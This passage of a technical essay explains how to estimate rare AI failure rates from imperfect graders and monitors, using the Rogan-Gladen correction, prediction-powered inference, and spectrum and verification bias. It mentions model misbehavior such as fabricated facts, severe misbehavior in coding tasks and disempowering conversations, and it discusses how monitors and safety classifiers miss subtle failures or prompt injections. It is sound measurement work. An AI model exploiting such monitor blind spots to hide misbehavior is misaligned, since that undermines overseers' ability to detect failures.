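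Even without adjudicated negatives, the true rate can't exceed $a/\mathrm{Se}$, apart from sampling error, because false flags can only raise the apparent rate $a$. A low apparent rate also limits the false-flag rate. OpenAI's measured rates of extremist content in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns across four GPT-5-series models. If the grader had the same false-flag rate on all four, that rate was at most 0.1 per 100,000, and at least 98% of the flags on the model with the highest rate were real.

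### Assuming the failure rate or estimating it

Medical textbooks often recompute a test's predictive value for a new population, using the disease's frequency in that population as an input. For the example grader, an assumed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a predictive value of 8%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 47%. As with the case-control correction, the formula cannot determine which rate is right.

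Rogan and Gladen's method can estimate the failure rate because it also uses the share of real cases that the grader flags. That share would be 0.109% at the lower failure rate and 0.190% at the higher one.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *label shift*. The mix of failures and acceptable outputs differs between two sets of cases, but each type of output is similar in both sets. Lipton and colleagues (2018) estimate the new mix from any classifier's labels by solving one equation per type of label. With two types, the solution is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

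Saerens and colleagues (2002) use probability scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Their method starts with a guess at the new failure rate and adjusts every score to match it. For instance, a score of 90% from a grader calibrated on a set with 20% failures becomes 0.36% if only 1 in 10,000 cases is a failure. The average of the adjusted scores is the next guess, and the calculation repeats until the guess stops changing.

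All these methods assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the enriched set and in real use, which may be false if, say, failures in real use are subtler. But they do not require the failure rate to be the same. Predictive value depends on the failure rate, so a developer who applied the enriched set's predictive value of 99.6% to real use would treat nearly every flag as a failure and overestimate the rate 11-fold.

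### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a different correction, which needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In its applications, intervals that treated a model's predictions as true labels always missed the correct value. The method uses a small sample with human labels to measure the average error of the predictions, then subtracts it:

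1. The grader labels a large random sample of real use. In the example it flags 0.109% of a million outputs.
2. People review another random sample from the same traffic, and the grader labels it too. Among 100,000 outputs, reviewers might find 10 failures, while the grader flags 109 outputs, of which 9 are failures.
3. The developer subtracts the flagged share from the failure rate that reviewers found. The result is $0.010\%-0.109\%$, or −0.099 percentage points.
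4. It adds this difference to the apparent rate from the large sample: $0.109\%-0.099\%=0.010\%$.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general form with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the grader:

$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j-\lambda g_j\right).$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the grader flags an output and 0 if not, $y$ is the reviewers' label, $n$ is the size of the large sample, and $m$ is the size of the reviewed sample. The steps above use $\lambda=1$, while setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the grader. The estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, so the developer can choose the value that makes it most precise. This tuned version is called *PPI++*.

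In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people review a random sample, unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise in large samples as any standard method can be. The table applies their variance formulas to the example grader. It shows roughly how many human labels each method needs for a standard error of 10% of the true rate, if the number of graded cases is unlimited.

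| Method | Failure rate of 20% | Failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 400 | 1.0 million |
| Rogan-Gladen | 58 | 12.5 million |
| Prediction-powered inference | 51 | 10.1 million |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 51 | 0.93 million |

At a failure rate of 20%, using the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by seven-eighths. At 1 in 10,000, the best method reduces it by 7%, and the other two do much worse than ignoring the grader. Plain prediction-powered inference has to estimate the average disagreement between the grader and the reviewers, and they disagree on about 101 of every 100,000 outputs, even though only 10 of every 100,000 are failures. The tuned version avoids this problem by giving the grader a weight of only 0.08.

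Choosing that weight also requires data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the grader's labels correlate strongly enough with them, and that the required correlation depends on the number of human labels. In the example, the correlation is 0.27, compared with 0.93 on the enriched set. A random sample of 2,000 reviewed outputs would have an 82% chance of containing no failures, in which case the best weight and the failure rate would both appear to be zero.

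Chen and colleagues' experiments cover much more common outcomes. Their simulations used true rates of 10% to 90%. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide and so covered most of the possible range.

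One advantage of Rogan-Gladen for enriched sets is that the human labels needn't come from the target distribution. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the human-labeled set had a different success rate from the test set, but Rogan-Gladen did not. When failures are rare, this bias can be far larger than the true rate. On the enriched set in the example, the true rate is 1.92 percentage points above the apparent rate. Adding that difference to the apparent rate in real use gives 2.0%, about 200 times the true rate.

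A developer can avoid this by weighting the human-labeled cases to match real use, if it knows their sampling probabilities. Pinterest draws its validation labels from the same probability sample as its estimates, because a validation set chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates if the grader makes more mistakes on heavily viewed or high-risk content.

### A grader that flags nothing

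In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate decided whether each simulated conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order.

Putting an apparent rate of zero into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, so the correction can't recover any of the defects, because this gate's sensitivity to them was close to zero. If a grader flags failures only as often as acceptable outputs, the denominator $\mathrm{Se}-\phi$ is zero, and every true failure rate fits the data equally well. If a grader known to have a sensitivity of 90% raised no flags, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 3.3% of conversations.

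The gate reported no failures because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge read each conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220, but these notes could not trigger a failure. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and 113 of the 114 problems it noted with confirmations or shopping carts went under "brand voice". A developer could fix this by adding the missing categories and letting them trigger a failure, without improving the judge.

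Zhang and colleagues also calculated that if a gate with a sensitivity of about 20% flagged 10% of conversations, the corrected rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the sensitivity and specificity they assumed. They call this only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because they had not measured specificity and had measured sensitivity per type of defect, not per conversation.

Their human labels were imperfect too. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Missed defects would bias an estimate downward, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers' false alarms could matter more. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs would overestimate the rate as badly as the example grader, and there would be no better labels to correct the estimate with. A majority vote among three such reviewers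 would wrongly reject about 3 in a million acceptable outputs, but only if their mistakes were independent.

### Comparing two models with the same grader

If a grader has the same error rates on two models, the difference between their apparent rates is $(\mathrm{Se}-\phi)$ times the true difference. For true rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, the example grader would give apparent rates of 0.109% and 0.118%. The safer model still has the lower apparent rate, but the other model's is only 8% higher instead of double. Detecting this difference would take about 2.2 million graded cases per model, which is feasible for an automated grader.

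This stops working if the false-flag rates differ even slightly. Suppose both models fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, but the grader wrongly flags 0.10% of acceptable outputs from model A and 0.15% from model B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A developer who measured the grader's error rates on A and reused them for B would get corrected failure rates of 1.0 per 10,000 for A and 6.6 for B, so B would look almost seven times as dangerous as A when the two are equally safe. To detect the difference in false-flag rates, the developer would need about 78,000 outputs adjudicated as acceptable from each model.

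Fiedler tested this kind of reuse on two models' answers to biology questions, using two judges. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
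| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Reusing one calibration made the error much worse, and the 95% intervals excluded the true value. Using separate calibrations for Rogan-Gladen gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and it needs human labels for each model's own answers. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to share labels between models turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

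As a check, Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as *Youden's J*, for each model. On the biology questions, J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's, a clear warning against using a shared calibration. On the mathematics questions, the values were closer and did not differ significantly, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the models were practically tied.

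J is a poor warning sign when failures are rare. In the example with models A and B, it is 0.899 for one and 0.8985 for the other. Both values look excellent and the gap looks negligible because J weights a percentage point of specificity the same as a percentage point of sensitivity. A developer measuring rare failures should instead compare the false-flag rates relative to the failure rate it hopes to measure.

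OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two examples of false flags affecting a comparison. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.5's failure rate for hate was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also compared deception in representative ChatGPT conversations and found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4. It suspects that removing identifying details from the conversations caused false flags, possibly at different rates for the two models. For instance, an answer might look invented if the details it relied on had been removed.

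The card also reports a rate of 0.01% for severe misbehavior in replayed coding tasks, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI measured its monitor's sensitivity on 21 real transcripts of such behavior and got 97.6%. Correcting for that sensitivity would raise the rate by about 2% of its value, but a false-flag rate of 0.005% would mean about half the flags were false. Ruling out a false-flag rate that high would take 60,000 adjudicated negatives with no false flags, and the false-flag rate could still differ between the two models within that limit.

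## Spectrum bias: grader accuracy that changes with the cases

The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in real use as in the validation set. Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test's accuracy often changes with the patients who take it.

### Very sick patients and plainly healthy ones

In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that testing too narrow a range of patients can make a diagnostic test look better than it is. Very sick patients are easy to detect, and plainly healthy people rarely trigger false alarms. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which seemed very promising at first but later disappointed.

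A test's accuracy can change with the cases because most diseases come in degrees, and tests make most of their mistakes near the line between sick and healthy. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined as a score of at least 7 on a scale such as blood sugar. They lowered everyone's scores until the share of sick people fell from about 50% to 2%. Most of those still sick were then just over the line, and most healthy people were far below it, so sensitivity fell and specificity rose. But they also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which accuracy changed significantly with the frequency of disease in only about a third.

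A *spectrum effect* is a real difference in a test's accuracy between groups. *Spectrum bias* is the error from using one group's accuracy figures for another. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define bias more narrowly, as a difference that changes how far a test result should shift the odds of disease. That definition suits a doctor with one patient better than an evaluator estimating a rate. Suppose the example grader's sensitivity and false-flag rate both halved in real use. Each flag would be just as strong evidence of a failure, but there would be half as many flags. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, correcting the flag rate with the old error rates would give a negative estimate of the failure rate.

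Elie and Coste analyzed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear, the test's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 60%. In routine screening, where 5% of the women had the disease, the figures were 70% and 94%, which imply that the test flagged about 9% of the women screened. Correcting that 9% with the clinic's false-positive rate of 40% would again give a negative disease rate.

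Part of the gap came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists reread them without knowing the women's history and settled their disagreements, the gap in specificity shrank from 34 points to 15. A language-model grader might also flag more outputs if the evaluator tells it that the outputs come from an attack test, so the evaluator should give it the same context in validation and in real use.

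Accuracy can differ greatly even when the staff and procedure stay the same. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) had the same pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies from Portugal and Mozambique. Microscopy found 96.2% of the infections detected by a DNA test in the Portuguese patients, but only 66.3% in the Mozambican ones. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were light in Mozambique, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. Microscopy found infections in 63.7% of the Mozambican patients. Dividing by the Portuguese sensitivity to correct for missed infections raises that only to 66%, while the DNA test found infections in 93.1%.

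Leaving doubtful cases out of a validation set similarly makes a test look more accurate. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, checked COVID-19 antibody tests on 856 blood samples from a population survey, then repeated the analysis without the 241 borderline samples. The sensitivity of one commercial test rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and that of the laboratory's own test from 89.2% to 98.2%. Specificity changed little. For the laboratory's test it rose from 98.9% to 99.1%, but that 0.2-point change is 20 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An AI evaluator who discards outputs on which reviewers disagree makes the same kind of selection.

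Studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", according to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. They cite a 1999 review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which this design tripled the *diagnostic odds ratio* (the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people). That would make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have 87% for both. In a later analysis of 487 studies, the factor was 4.9, but only five of the studies used this design, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37.

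### Blatant and subtle failures

Let $s_k$ be the share of failures at severity level $k$ and $\mathrm{Se}_k$ the grader's sensitivity at that level. Its overall sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{Se}=\sum_k s_k\,\mathrm{Se}_k,$$

which changes with the mix of failures even if the grader treats every individual case in the same way. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones. An enriched validation set might contain mostly blatant failures, while most failures in real use are subtle.

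| Per 1,000 failures | Validation set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures | 800 | 200 |
| Subtle failures | 200 | 800 |
| Blatant failures flagged | 760 | 190 |
| Subtle failures flagged | 80 | 320 |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Even if the developer removes every false flag, dividing the 510 flagged failures by 0.84 gives an estimate of 607 failures, which is 39% too low.

Real graders show a similar pattern. *BingoGuard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 988 model responses, most of them harmful, which people had sorted into four levels of severity. For invasion of privacy, responses at level 1 discuss the topic, those at level 2 give general instructions, those at level 3 give detailed instructions, and those at level 4 give instructions that someone could act on. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each classifier detected.

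| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

The figures for level 1 are low partly because other safety policies may count those responses as acceptable. If the worked example used only levels 2 and 4 in place of "subtle" and "blatant", the estimate would be 25% too low with Llama Guard 3 and 17% too low with GPT-4o.

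Sensitivity also varies by topic and type of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test for agents. It wrongly blocked similar shares of acceptable cases in the two sets, 9% and 10%, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model caught 30.4% of sexual images and 14.9% of images related to self-harm. More than 90% of its flags were correct in each category, so checking only the flagged images would not reveal how many it missed.

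The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the number of failures changes but their kind does not. It worked when Landesberg and Narayan varied the balance of good and bad answers in their calibration data, and in earlier simulations by Lee and colleagues. But neither experiment made the bad answers subtler, the change that causes spectrum bias.

The mix of blatant and subtle failures can also change from one model to the next. If safety training turned 600 of every 800 blatant failures into subtle ones, the example grader's flags would fall from 840 to 510. The new model would look 39% safer even though it would fail just as often.

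Much smaller differences in sensitivity can reverse a close comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge identifies passing answers with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A new version of a system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is only 87% on the new version's answers, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

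### Harmless conversations missing from the validation set

The false-flag rate also averages over different kinds of acceptable output, and ordinary traffic contains kinds that a validation set may lack. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three moderation models on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that can cover a therapist's routine suggestions.

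If 1 in 1,000 real conversations resembled these and a grader wrongly flagged a quarter of them, that would add 2.5 false flags per 10,000 conversations. At a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, these false flags would outnumber the real failures by 2.5 to 1. A validation set of 2,000 random conversations would contain only about two such conversations. A hand-picked set might contain none, in which case the specificity measured on it would not reflect these errors.

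Enriched sets can also make specificity look too low, because their designers often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guardrails (classifiers that block harmful requests) on difficult and ordinary harmless prompts. One text guardrail's false-positive rate was 65 percentage points higher on the difficult prompts, while another's was 9 points higher. A developer therefore can't use the gap measured for one guardrail to adjust another's false-positive rate.

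*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms on the deployment's own harmless traffic, or adjusting the measured rate to match that traffic. The adjustment requires knowing the grader's false-alarm rate on each kind of harmless traffic.

### Benchmark scores and real traffic

Few studies have measured the same safety classifier on both a benchmark and real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested small Polish classifiers on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts, and on 3,000 real user prompts. For the smaller model, 98.5% of flags were correct on the benchmark, compared with 77.65% on real prompts. Most of that drop is expected, because harmful prompts are much rarer in real use.

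Changing the classifier's threshold for crime cut the smaller model's sensitivity on the benchmark from 70.2% to 55.7% and lowered its overall benchmark score. It also nearly halved the false-positive rate on real prompts, from 1.20% to 0.63%. An evaluator with only the benchmark would probably have rejected the change. Wróbel and colleagues did not report sensitivity on real prompts, so it is unclear how many more harmful prompts the new version missed there.

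Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, had a more extreme problem with the same benchmark, where 97% of the prompts involve crime. When they used it to set their own classifier's thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Adding safe text to the calibration data fixed this but lowered sensitivity to adversarial prompts. On this benchmark, a classifier that flagged every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 out of 1 on one common measure of accuracy.

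Even a held-out test set can hide the problem if it comes from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time on held-out prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but 91.2% of the time on datasets it had never seen. Its ranking errors were about 29 times as common on the new datasets, and real traffic could differ from the training data even more.

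*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured sensitivity directly on ordinary social media posts. In a random sample of all posts on the social network Bluesky, moderation had labeled only 22.2% of the harmful ones. The paper also checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, and 83.7% of them were. A grader like this would be right about most of the outputs it flagged but would miss more than three-quarters of failures.

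*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on language models. The judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic. But people had labeled only outputs that another judge had flagged as harmful, and 22% of those were actually harmful. This left out plain refusals, which most judges would classify correctly, so the judges' accuracy across all outputs was probably higher.

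The paper also offers a set of test behaviors that judges can assess more consistently. Those behaviors would make attacks easier to compare, but a judge's accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on ordinary failures, just as removing borderline blood samples made the antibody tests look more accurate than they were.

### Separate sensitivities for each severity level

A developer could measure sensitivity at each level of severity and average the results, weighting each level by its share of all failures in real use, including those the grader missed. Shares of flagged failures would give blatant failures too much weight, because the grader misses more of the subtle ones. In the example, 37% of flagged failures are blatant, compared with 20% of all failures. Using the 37% gives a sensitivity of 0.605 and an estimate of 843 failures instead of 1,000.

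Dividing each level's count by its own sensitivity avoids this error:

$$\frac{190}{0.95}+\frac{320}{0.40}=200+800=1{,}000.$$

This works only if the grader catches subtle failures as often in real use as it does in the validation set. If it caught only 20% of the subtle failures in real use, it would flag 160 of them, and the same calculation would give 600 failures. The developer would see fewer flagged subtle failures and could not tell whether the model had produced fewer or the grader had missed more.

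Small validation samples add uncertainty. If the 40% came from 100 subtle failures, its 95% interval would be about 31% to 50%, and the estimated total would range from about 840 to 1,240. Sorting by severity is also difficult. In *BingoGuard*, annotators agreed only moderately on severity levels (kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Validation cases from real traffic

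Drawing validation cases at random from real use gives the right mix of failures and of acceptable outputs. But when failures are rare, finding enough of them takes so many human reviews that the reviews alone would give the developer a good estimate of the failure rate.

Medical researchers reduce the cost of studying rare diseases with *nested case-control* designs, which sample patients with and without the disease from one well-defined group. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* reports that such samples of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis gave accuracy estimates similar to those from the whole group. However, the design mainly saves money on running the test under study, and researchers still need to know who has the disease. AI developers can already run the grader cheaply, but finding the true failures is expensive.

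Random sampling is more practical for measuring specificity, since nearly every real output is acceptable. The sample still has to be large, but it includes therapy conversations, translations and other harmless uses in their real proportions. A developer could measure specificity on random traffic and sensitivity on an enriched set, then allow for uncertainty about how severe real failures are.

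### Bounds over plausible mixes

When the severity mix is unknown, the developer can calculate the failure rate for a range of mixes. With 510 flagged failures, the total number of real failures would be 537 if all were blatant and 1,275 if all were subtle. If the developer had good reason to think between 10% and 50% were blatant, the range would narrow to 756 to 1,121.

These bounds hold only if the validation set includes failures as hard to detect as the hardest real ones. Llama Guard 3's sensitivity varies by a factor of 1.7 across levels 2 to 4, but by a factor of 7.6 when level 1 is included. The range is therefore much wider if the developer counts the mildest responses as failures.

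Uncertainty about harmless traffic can matter even more. For the example grader in the previous section, a false-flag rate of 0.1% gave a corrected failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If that 0.1% came from unusually difficult harmless cases and the rate on ordinary traffic were 0.02%, the corrected failure rate would be 9.9 in 10,000, about ten times as high. Going from all blatant to all subtle failures changes the estimate by a factor of only 2.4.

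## Verification bias: when only flagged cases are checked

To measure a grader's sensitivity, a developer has to find failures that the grader missed. If human reviewers see only flagged outputs, they will never find any. The grader caught every failure they know about, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Patients with a positive test usually get the definitive examination, and most others don't. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons. Surgeons can't take a biopsy when a scan shows no lesion, some examinations are too dangerous for low-risk patients, and some patients or doctors decide against the examination.

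Verification bias can inflate a test's apparent sensitivity and lower its apparent specificity. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan whose sensitivity appeared to be 98% and its specificity 13%. After correction, they were 65% and 67%. Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the investigators had not recognized.

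### The Begg-Greenes correction

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which doctors use a scan to screen 500 people for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Biopsied | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

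Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal for 35 of 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal ones, so most of the cancers that the scan missed are not in the data.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the biopsy results in each group hold for the whole group. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of positive and negative tests, and $v_1$ and $v_0$ the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. Then

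$$\mathrm{Se}=\frac{n_1v_1}{n_1v_1+n_0v_0}, \qquad p=\frac{n_1v_1+n_0v_0}{n_1+n_0},$$

where $p$ is the share of all patients with the disease. In the example, the corrected sensitivity is 67 in 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan misses many cancers but seldom raises a false alarm, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

The correction depends on how doctors chose whom to biopsy. Let $D$ be the patient's true state, $T$ the test result, $X$ any other recorded features, and $V=1$ if the patient had the definitive examination. The assumption is

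$$P(D\mid T,X,V=1)=P(D\mid T,X).$$

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded features, those whom doctors examined are no more likely to be sick than those they didn't. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had symptoms, the correction would overestimate the cancers among the other 360. Recording the symptoms would let researchers correct separately for patients with and without them. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the same data. They can't test the similar assumption behind reweighting that way either.

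Adding features soon leaves too few patients in each group. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analyzed a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, which he was given because separate software had detected a lesion. Applied literally, the Begg-Greenes formula would extend his result to the other 220 and count either all of them or none of them as having cancer.

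Two alternatives are common. *Inverse-probability weighting* treats the verified patients as a stratified sample and weights each by one over their chance of verification. In the scan example, each biopsied patient with a normal scan counts as 10 and each with an abnormal scan as 1.33, which gives the same answer as the Begg and Greenes method. *Multiple imputation* fills in the missing results with plausible random values many times, analyzes each completed dataset and combines the answers. Day and colleagues recommend it when verification depends on several tests, because it can handle many features at once.

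Both alternatives normally make the same assumption about who gets verified, so agreement between the methods does not show that the assumption holds. In the simulations in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), the established methods and two new ones performed similarly. But either 10% or 40% of the simulated patients were sick, and 40% of patients with negative tests had the definitive examination. AI developers usually see far lower failure rates and review a much smaller share of unflagged outputs.

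### One failure among 2,000 unflagged transcripts

Suppose a grader reads a million transcripts and flags 1,000. Reviewers check all 1,000 and confirm 200 failures. If the developer stops there, the failure rate appears to be 0.02% and the grader's sensitivity 100%. Suppose the reviewers then also check a random 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find one failure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
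|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 200 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 499.5 |
| Estimated failures | 200 | about 500 |

The estimated total is 700, so the sensitivity is 200 in 700, or 29%. The estimated failure rate is 0.07%, more than three times what it would be without that one transcript.

The estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 2,000 allows between 13 and 2,800 missed failures among the unflagged transcripts. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.021% to 0.30%, and the sensitivity anywhere from 94% down to 7%. If there really are 500 missed failures, another random sample of 2,000 could easily give a different answer:

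| Failures found in 2,000 | Probability | Estimated rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.02% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.07% | 29% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.12% | 17% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.17% or more | 12% or less |

Even so, the developer can use the sample to put an upper bound on the number of missed failures, which the flagged transcripts alone can't provide. If reviewers had found no failures in the sample, the rule of three would still have put that bound at about 1,500.

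The developer could also divide the 3,000 reviews better. Checking only 100 of the flagged transcripts would free 900 reviews for unflagged ones and still give an estimate of 200 flagged failures, give or take about 40. That error is much smaller than the uncertainty about the missed failures. To estimate the missed failures with a standard error of about 20%, reviewers would need to find around 25 of them, which would take about 50,000 reviews.

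### The screening step in a study of Claude.ai

Developers often use a cheap model to screen a large dataset and a stronger one to grade what remains. The stronger model grades only the cases that pass the screen, so checking its labels can't reveal cases the screen wrongly dropped.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used this design on 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai. The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or that the user was handing value judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every conversation and passed 110,233 (7.4%) to Claude Opus 4.5, which rated their severity. The study reports severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140.

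Sharma and colleagues report that the screen retains almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a related risk factor, such as a user in crisis. They measured this by running both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku dropped 12.07% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any of these measures, and 11.70% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on disempowerment potential itself.

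If Haiku dropped 11.7% of the severe belief-distortion cases in ordinary traffic, as it did in the rated conversations, the true rate would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This small correction assumes that the screen works equally well on both sets. But Haiku kept 21.6% of the rated conversations and only 7.4% of the ordinary ones, so the sets clearly differ. If relevant cases in ordinary traffic are subtler, Haiku may miss more of them.

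A small miss rate would matter because the screen dropped nearly 1.4 million conversations. The 11.7% figure implies that it missed about 150 severe cases, or 1 in 9,200 dropped conversations. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the screen would have missed about 1,400, and the published rate of severe cases would be less than half the true one. Anthropic could check this by running Opus on a random sample of dropped conversations. A sample of 110,000, about as many as Opus graded in the main study, would contain about 12 severe cases at the lower miss rate and 110 at the higher one.

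The validation also treated Opus's labels as the truth, so a severe case that both models overlooked would not count as a miss. Some of the 12% may also be deliberate exclusions, since Sharma and colleagues instructed the screen to exclude users with malicious intent.

Opus's false alarms could bias the rate the other way. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of one human labeler on 50 conversations, which deliberately included extra severe cases. On a four-level severity scale, the ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But if Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many severe cases as the study found. At that error rate, a sample of 50 would have at least a 60% chance of containing no such error.

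The published rates are therefore best read as the share of conversations that passed Haiku's screen and Opus then rated as severe. The true rate could plausibly be lower or higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only to reports that passed the first screen, because the sample that people read came from that group. Relevant reports are much more common there than in the full set, so false positives distort the estimate less. But this kind of correction can't account for the reports that the first screen missed.

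### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases together

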